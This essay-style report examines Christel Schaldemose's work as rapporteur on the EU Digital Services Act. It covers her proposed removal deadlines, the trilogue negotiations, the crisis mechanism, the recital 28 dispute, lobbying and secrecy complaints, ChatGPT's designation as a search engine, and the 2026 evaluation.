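By the time Schaldemose visited Washington, the Trump administration was calling the DSA an attack on free speech. Laura Caroli, who interviewed her at CSIS, quoted the phrase "digital censorship" from Vice President JD Vance's recent speech in Munich and mentioned a White House memorandum that threatened tariffs against countries that fine American companies.

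Schaldemose said Vance's speech was "completely off". She mainly argued that the DSA does not define what is illegal. She gave the example of Holocaust denial, which is a crime in Germany but not in Denmark. Once someone reported a post denying the Holocaust, X would have to take it down in Germany, while in Denmark people might just argue with its author. She added that platforms choose their own ways to reduce systemic risks and don't have to use fact-checkers, which she called an "arm length principle". She also said that much of the removal Europeans attribute to EU law results from the platforms' own community standards.

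Schaldemose is right about who defines illegal content, because Article 3(h) refers to EU law and the laws of the member states. Her draft, published by the European Parliament in 2021, tried to narrow the Commission's definition "to avoid excessive takedowns of legal content". Her example was a video of a speeding car, which should not be illegal just because speeding is. Recital 12 of the final law contains a similar point about eyewitness videos of crimes.

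Her statement that "the DSA is not about the content" is less convincing. The systemic risks in Article 34 include harm to public debate, elections and public health, and lawful posts can contribute to all of these. Under Recital 84, companies should pay attention to misleading content, including disinformation. In the same interview, Schaldemose asked platforms to try to remove "real disinformation" that is meant to do harm, although disinformation is often legal.

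The critics' best argument is that a cautious company may hide or remove more lawful posts than it needs to, even if no official orders a removal, because it is hard to know in advance how much disinformation the Commission will tolerate. Platforms choose their own measures, but the Commission judges whether those measures were good enough and may impose a large fine if they were not. Schaldemose accepted this when she discussed Meta's decision to give up fact-checking. She said Meta was free to do so but would need other measures with "the same kind of impact".

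The law has some safeguards against companies removing too much. They must assess the risks to freedom of expression, and users have a right to an explanation and to complain when a platform removes or demotes their posts. Enforcement so far also supports Schaldemose. The Commission fined Temu and AliExpress over illegal products, and X over its checkmarks, advert archive and researchers' access to data. None of these fines was for leaving a lawful opinion online. The TikTok case comes closer to regulating lawful speech, but it is about how often the app repeats certain videos to the same person, not whether anyone may post them. "Censorship" is therefore a poor description of the DSA, though the worry about overcautious companies is reasonable.

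Some of her other reassurances were overstated. She said American companies had "all welcomed the DSA" during the negotiations, but CCIA Europe, which represents several of them, had objected to much of Parliament's text. She rightly described banning a platform as a last resort that needs a court's approval, but then said that the EU would not ban platforms, "at least not American platforms", although the law makes no such distinction.

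### Search engines and ChatGPT

The Commission's proposal gave social networks and marketplaces as examples of online platforms. Schaldemose's draft added search engines, on the grounds that the DSA should cover every service that plays an important role in spreading illegal content. The classification was awkward because a platform, in the DSA, stores and publishes material at its users' request, while a search engine mostly indexes websites whose owners never asked it to.

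The governments also included search engines in their position of November 2021. The final law defines them separately in Article 3(j) and applies the systemic-risk duties to those that reach 45 million users, the same threshold as for very large platforms. Schaldemose therefore got search engines into the law, but not as platforms. The law's two bans on targeted advertising apply only to platforms, so they do not cover search engines.

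On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, so the separate definition now covers a type of service that hardly anyone had in mind in 2021. According to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, which include assessing risks to minors and to users' mental well-being.

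Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain why a chatbot fits the definition of a search engine. Article 3(j) covers services that let people search "in principle, all websites", and ChatGPT now has a built-in web search. OpenAI reported 159.1 million users of that function, about three and a half times the threshold. It is less clear whether the search engine rules apply when ChatGPT answers from its training without searching the web, for example when a teenager asks it for a diet plan. Vermeulen and Lemoine expect many questions about the designation to remain open until the Commission's supervision is under way.

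## Removal of illegal content and the deal under the French presidency

Schaldemose's most criticised proposal was a fixed deadline, in hours or days, for removing illegal content. She wanted it to replace the Commission's wording, which, like the e-Commerce Directive, only required hosting services to act "expeditiously".

### 24 hours or seven days

Schaldemose's *Draft Report* (2021) would have given hosting services 24 hours to remove illegal content that could seriously harm public policy, public security, public health or consumers' health and safety, and seven days to remove all other illegal content. A service that missed a limit for "objectively justifiable technical or operational reasons" would have had to explain the delay to whoever had reported the content.

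Schaldemose argued that platforms need time to judge whether something is legal, but that some posts do too much damage to stay up for a week. She also wanted the same procedure in every member state. Germany's Network Enforcement Act of 2017 already had limits of 24 hours and seven days, but its shorter limit was for posts that were obviously illegal. Her shorter limit depended on how much harm a post could do, and the legality of a harmful post may be very hard to judge.

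The rapporteurs for the Culture and Legal Affairs committees wanted to go further and suggested a 30-minute limit for removing illegal streams of live broadcasts, according to Cullen International's *Digital Services Act proposal* (2021).

If someone reported a post urging people to block the gates of a power station during a strike, the platform would have to decide within a day whether the post broke national law and whether it could seriously harm public security. The platform would lose almost nothing by deleting it. Keeping it up could make the platform liable, because Schaldemose had put the deadlines in the article on the liability exemption.

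EDRi's *DSA should promote open and fair digital environment* (2021) chiefly accused Schaldemose of turning platforms into "judge, jury and executioner". EDRi also warned that governments could use the undefined term "public policy" to suppress their opponents. ARTICLE 19 expected platforms to meet the removal deadline by relying on automated filters, which often remove legal posts by mistake.

In its full briefing, ARTICLE 19 (2021) added that "seriously harmful to public policy" matched no known legal test. France's Constitutional Council had struck down a 24-hour deadline in the Avia law on online hate, although that law applied only to "manifestly" illegal content. ARTICLE 19 argued that if the French test was too vague, Schaldemose's was even vaguer.

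Wikimedia, the movement behind Wikipedia, was also worried about when the deadlines would start. Anna and Dimi explained in its monthly report on EU policy that most of the notices it receives are not about illegal content. But under the Commission's wording, almost any notice might have counted as "actual knowledge" of something illegal. Combined with Schaldemose's deadlines, this could have forced Wikimedia to rush its decisions on many unfounded complaints.

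The critics were right about "public policy", which was far too vague for a 24-hour limit. The seven-day limit is easier to defend, especially because services could miss it for good reasons.

France was Schaldemose's obvious ally. Anna and Dimi reported that its government wanted hard deadlines and that French members of Parliament were pushing for them in several committees. But Sweden, Ireland and Finland wanted the removal rules to cover only "clearly illegal" content.

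Schaldemose gave up the idea in November 2021. Table.Media reported that she had found no support for it and would not propose specific deadlines. Article 16 of the final law only requires hosting services to decide on notices in a "timely" manner, and Breyer counted the absence of a fixed deadline as a win.

The General Product Safety Regulation of 2023 did set fixed deadlines for removing dangerous products. Its rapporteur, Dita Charanzová, and Schaldemose debated at length which rules belonged in which text, according to *Highlights from Last Week*, a newsletter from the German internet industry association eco. Most of the rules on products went into Charanzová's text. IMCO wanted marketplaces to remove a dangerous product within one day of a notice from an authority, but the final regulation gives them two working days.

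### Politicians' accounts

Schaldemose's draft would also have required platforms to get a court's approval before suspending an account "of public interest", such as a politician's. She thought a company should not make that decision alone. Less than five months earlier, Twitter and Facebook had suspended Donald Trump while he was US president, though she didn't mention the case in her written justification.

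EDRi pointed out the contradiction in not trusting platforms to suspend a politician without a judge but trusting them to suspend everyone else. ARTICLE 19 wanted judicial oversight for any account that allegedly broke the law. This would be fairer but hard to carry out, because platforms close millions of accounts, many of them run by spammers.

The final law has no special protection for politicians. It gives all users the right to complain to the platform and then to take the dispute to an independent body outside the courts. Schaldemose had more success with these complaint rules. She proposed that people whose notices a platform had rejected should also be able to complain, and that the outside bodies should decide within 90 days. The final law includes both ideas, although it allows more time for complicated disputes. It omits her seven-day target for platforms to answer complaints.

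### Five trilogues

The trilogues began on 31 January 2022, eleven days after Parliament adopted its mandate, and continued on 15 February. Breyer's timetable lists 17 internal technical meetings on Parliament's side between the first and last trilogues. Schaldemose reported to IMCO after each of the first three trilogues.

Russia invaded Ukraine between the second trilogue and the third, which took place on 15 March. In her statement on the third trilogue, published in the European Parliament's *Digital Services Act (DSA)* (2022), Schaldemose said that the pandemic and the war had exposed the shortcomings of the existing rules. The negotiators had discussed risk assessment and marketplaces. She had asked for more tools against disinformation, better consumer protection on marketplaces, more transparency in recommender systems, and stronger rules on dark patterns and advertising.

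These were most of the mandate's main subjects, so a lot was still open after six weeks. But she said that the two sides were "getting closer" and that she expected a deal under the French presidency.

The fourth trilogue, on 31 March, ended without an agreement. Agence Europe then reported that a source close to the talks had given 22 or 28 April as the target. On 20 April Schaldemose told IMCO that she was optimistic but could not promise anything. She said the negotiators had already discussed exemptions, small firms, a crisis mechanism and how to organise enforcement, but she refused to go into detail at such a critical stage. Advertising to minors and dark patterns remained unresolved.

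France had reasons to hurry. Its presidency of the Council ended on 30 June, and President Emmanuel Macron faced Marine Le Pen in the second round of the French election on 24 April. A law to control the American technology companies would have given him a success to show voters. But the election was probably not a firm deadline, since 28 April would have been too late for it.

The final trilogue ran from 10 am on Friday 22 April to about 2 am on Saturday, lasting more than 16 hours according to Agence Europe's *DSA, provisional agreement between EU Council and European Parliament*. By then the official election campaign had been over for about two hours, so Macron could hardly use the deal in it.

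In a statement right after the session, Breyer was pleased that search engines would have no duty to remove content and that pornographic sites would not have to collect uploaders' phone numbers. The phone number requirement came from Parliament's own mandate, so members of Schaldemose's team did not all regret losing the same provisions.

EDRi liked the deal much more than her draft. In *EU negotiators approve good DSA, but more work is needed*, it praised the new notice procedure because platforms could follow it carefully without an immediate threat of liability. Jan Penfrat was relieved that the law did not require general monitoring. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2022), an American digital rights group, was more worried about the power of public authorities, which could still order many kinds of provider to remove allegedly illegal content or hand over information about anonymous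 users. EFF thought the safeguards were too weak.

### The crisis response mechanism

The deal also included a crisis response mechanism that neither Parliament nor the governments had in their negotiating positions. The Commission proposed it during the trilogues, after the invasion of Ukraine. Its 2020 proposal had contained only voluntary crisis protocols.

On 12 April, 15 organisations including EDRi, EFF and two Wikimedia associations objected to the proposed crisis mechanism in EDRi's *Public Statement on New Crisis Response Mechanism* (2022). The version they criticised would have let the Commission decide alone that a crisis existed and require very large platforms to respond. It could, for example, have told a video platform to limit the spread of Russian war propaganda. The definition of a crisis covered pandemics, terrorism and "emerging conflicts", and the measures had no time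 limit. The organisations noted that the COVID-19 pandemic was already in its third year.

They wanted a narrower definition, a short time limit, and review by Parliament and an independent court. They also questioned the need for the mechanism, because platforms can usually spot a crisis early and respond under their own terms and conditions.

They also objected on democratic grounds. Parliament had voted on a mandate in plenary, but a handful of negotiators were now adding emergency powers that its other 700 or so members had never debated. Those members could later reject the whole DSA but would have no realistic chance to remove one article. The statement made the same point about a proposal, which did not become law, to let national regulators treat smaller platforms like very large ones.

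Negotiators can agree on new provisions because both institutions still have to approve the result, so being new did not in itself make the mechanism illegitimate. But the organisations had a good point about scrutiny, particularly as the new article affected freedom of expression.

Schaldemose's own position on the mechanism is less clear. In March she asked for more instruments against disinformation, which suggests that she was open to the idea but does not show that she asked for this particular mechanism.

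The final version, Article 36, has several safeguards:

- The Commission can act only on a recommendation from the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators.
- There must be a serious threat to public security or public health in the EU or a significant part of it.
- Measures must be strictly necessary and proportionate, and last no more than three months, although the Commission can extend them by up to three more.
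- The Commission must publish its decision and report to Parliament and the Council.
- The platform chooses the specific measures itself.

EDRi credited campaigners with helping to win the regulators' role. Access Now, another digital rights group, still called the mechanism a "brash inclusion" in *The EU must hold VLOPs accountable*. The safeguards answer the complaints about vagueness and time limits fairly well, but no court has to approve a decision in advance, and Parliament receives a report but has no vote.

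### The dispute over recital 28

The agreement of 23 April settled the main political questions, but officials still had to write the final legal text. During this work the French presidency changed some of the recitals.

Recital 28 was supposed to explain the ban on general monitoring. The presidency's new wording opened the way to a stay-down obligation. To keep a deleted video from reappearing, a platform must compare every new upload with it, including uploads by people who have done nothing wrong. The wording would not have been binding, but a national government or court could have used it to justify such an obligation.

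Industry associations warned in a joint letter of 24 May, published by eco (2022), that the change would pave the way for "constant monitoring" and that companies could not implement it. Agence Europe named DOT Europe and the Developers Alliance among the organisations that sent their concerns to Commissioners Vestager and Breton. Digital rights groups, which usually oppose these companies, also lobbied against the wording.

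The text became public on 10 June, according to eco's *Highlights from the Past Week*. It still had an extra half-sentence on stay-down in recital 28 and a reference to gambling in recital 29. Digital Watch's *Digital Services Act (DSA) caught in a fight* described the gambling change as a way to protect some betting sites and posts from removal. Gambling is a sensitive subject because laws differ between countries, so a site licensed in Malta may be illegal elsewhere.

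The EPP, Renew, the Greens, The Left and the ECR all opposed the presidency's changes. France withdrew the stay-down wording before the governments' ambassadors approved the text on 15 June. eco's report on the withdrawal does not mention the gambling reference.

The text followed weeks of bilateral talks between Schaldemose and the presidency, according to eco. Digital Watch did not list her group, the S&D, among those objecting. Her draft report had also contained a stay-down duty for marketplaces, though with a warning that it must not lead to general monitoring.

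She may therefore have been willing to accept the French wording, but this evidence does not prove that she proposed it or agreed to it. The S&D's absence from the list of objectors means little by itself, because the ID group was missing too. Her talks with the presidency did produce a text that most of Parliament's groups would not accept, and pressure from those groups helped to get the stay-down wording removed.

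### The final votes and her reputation as a negotiator

IMCO approved the agreement on 16 June by 36 votes to 5, with 1 abstention. Klein reported six votes against in *Table.Briefing*, perhaps by counting the abstention. Schaldemose thanked everyone involved and said the DSA would "set the standard for the entire world".

The plenary adopted the law on 5 July by 539 votes to 54, with 30 abstentions. Fewer members voted against and fewer abstained than in January, so Schaldemose had kept Parliament's support despite the compromises with the governments and the dispute in June.

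The best evidence in her favour is that the final text kept a broad majority in a Parliament where her group held only about a fifth of the seats. EDRi, which had attacked her draft, accepted that the deal reflected "what was possible given the current political majorities". EDRi was judging the text, but its comment is also a fairly generous view of what a negotiator could have achieved.

Breyer, who had sat in the negotiations, was less generous about the process and complained of "take-it-or-leave-it compromises and last minute changes". He did not single out Schaldemose, and his list of wins and losses, like the criticisms from Access Now and EFF, is about the law rather than her performance. The dispute over recital 28 is probably the strongest argument against her handling of the file, because a rapporteur is supposed to know what the other groups will accept.

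### Secrecy, lobbying and the 53 days

SOMO's *Digital Services Act negotiations show the urgency to open up EU policy-making* (2022) came closest to a direct complaint about Schaldemose. SOMO, a Dutch centre that researches multinational companies, reported that more than 40 NGOs and trade unions had asked the negotiators in February to open up the trilogues. Neither the French presidency nor Parliament's lead members replied. The article does not name Schaldemose, but she was the lead member on the DSA.

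SOMO said the institutions had published no dates, agendas, notes or negotiating documents. They refused requests for documents or answered only after the talks had ended. The Commission replied to the groups' appeal two months after the last trilogue and argued that too much openness could slow negotiations and increase lobbying.

Parliament published Schaldemose's short statement on the third trilogue, with its date, so the complaint about dates is slightly exaggerated. But a few sentences after a meeting do not replace the proposals themselves, and her April briefing contained almost no detail.

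According to SOMO, Google, Spotify and the record industry's federation IFPI used up-to-date knowledge of the secret trilogues to lobby national governments on ranking systems, advertising and search engine liability. Google declared spending at least €6 million on EU lobbying and hired ten consultancies, while Facebook hired thirteen. Google, Facebook and IFPI had also given Schaldemose input on her draft.

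SOMO and Global Witness said that the public waited 53 days to see what the negotiators had agreed. Fifty-three days after 23 April is 15 June, when the ambassadors approved the text. If eco is right that a full version came out on 10 June, the wait was 48 days. The figure of 53 days is still defensible, because the June dispute changed the text again after its first release.

Who could read the text before its public release matters more than the five-day difference. The industry associations were already objecting to the new recital on 24 May, 17 days before the release. Some digital rights groups had also seen the changes by then or soon after, but anyone without good contacts in Brussels had to wait.

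### The evaluation of 2026

On 4 December 2026 the Commission asked the public for evidence on how well the DSA works. The Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on Digital Services Act* says the evaluation will cover subjects including the notice procedure, platforms' complaint systems, out-of-court dispute bodies and codes of conduct. It could therefore test whether platforms remove illegal content quickly enough without the deadlines that Schaldemose wanted, and whether the complaint rights she helped extend are useful in practice.

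Schaldemose's draft asked for the evaluation to cover codes of conduct and, where appropriate, to come with a proposal to amend the law. The call for evidence closes on 22 January 2027, and the Commission aims to finish the evaluation by November 2027.
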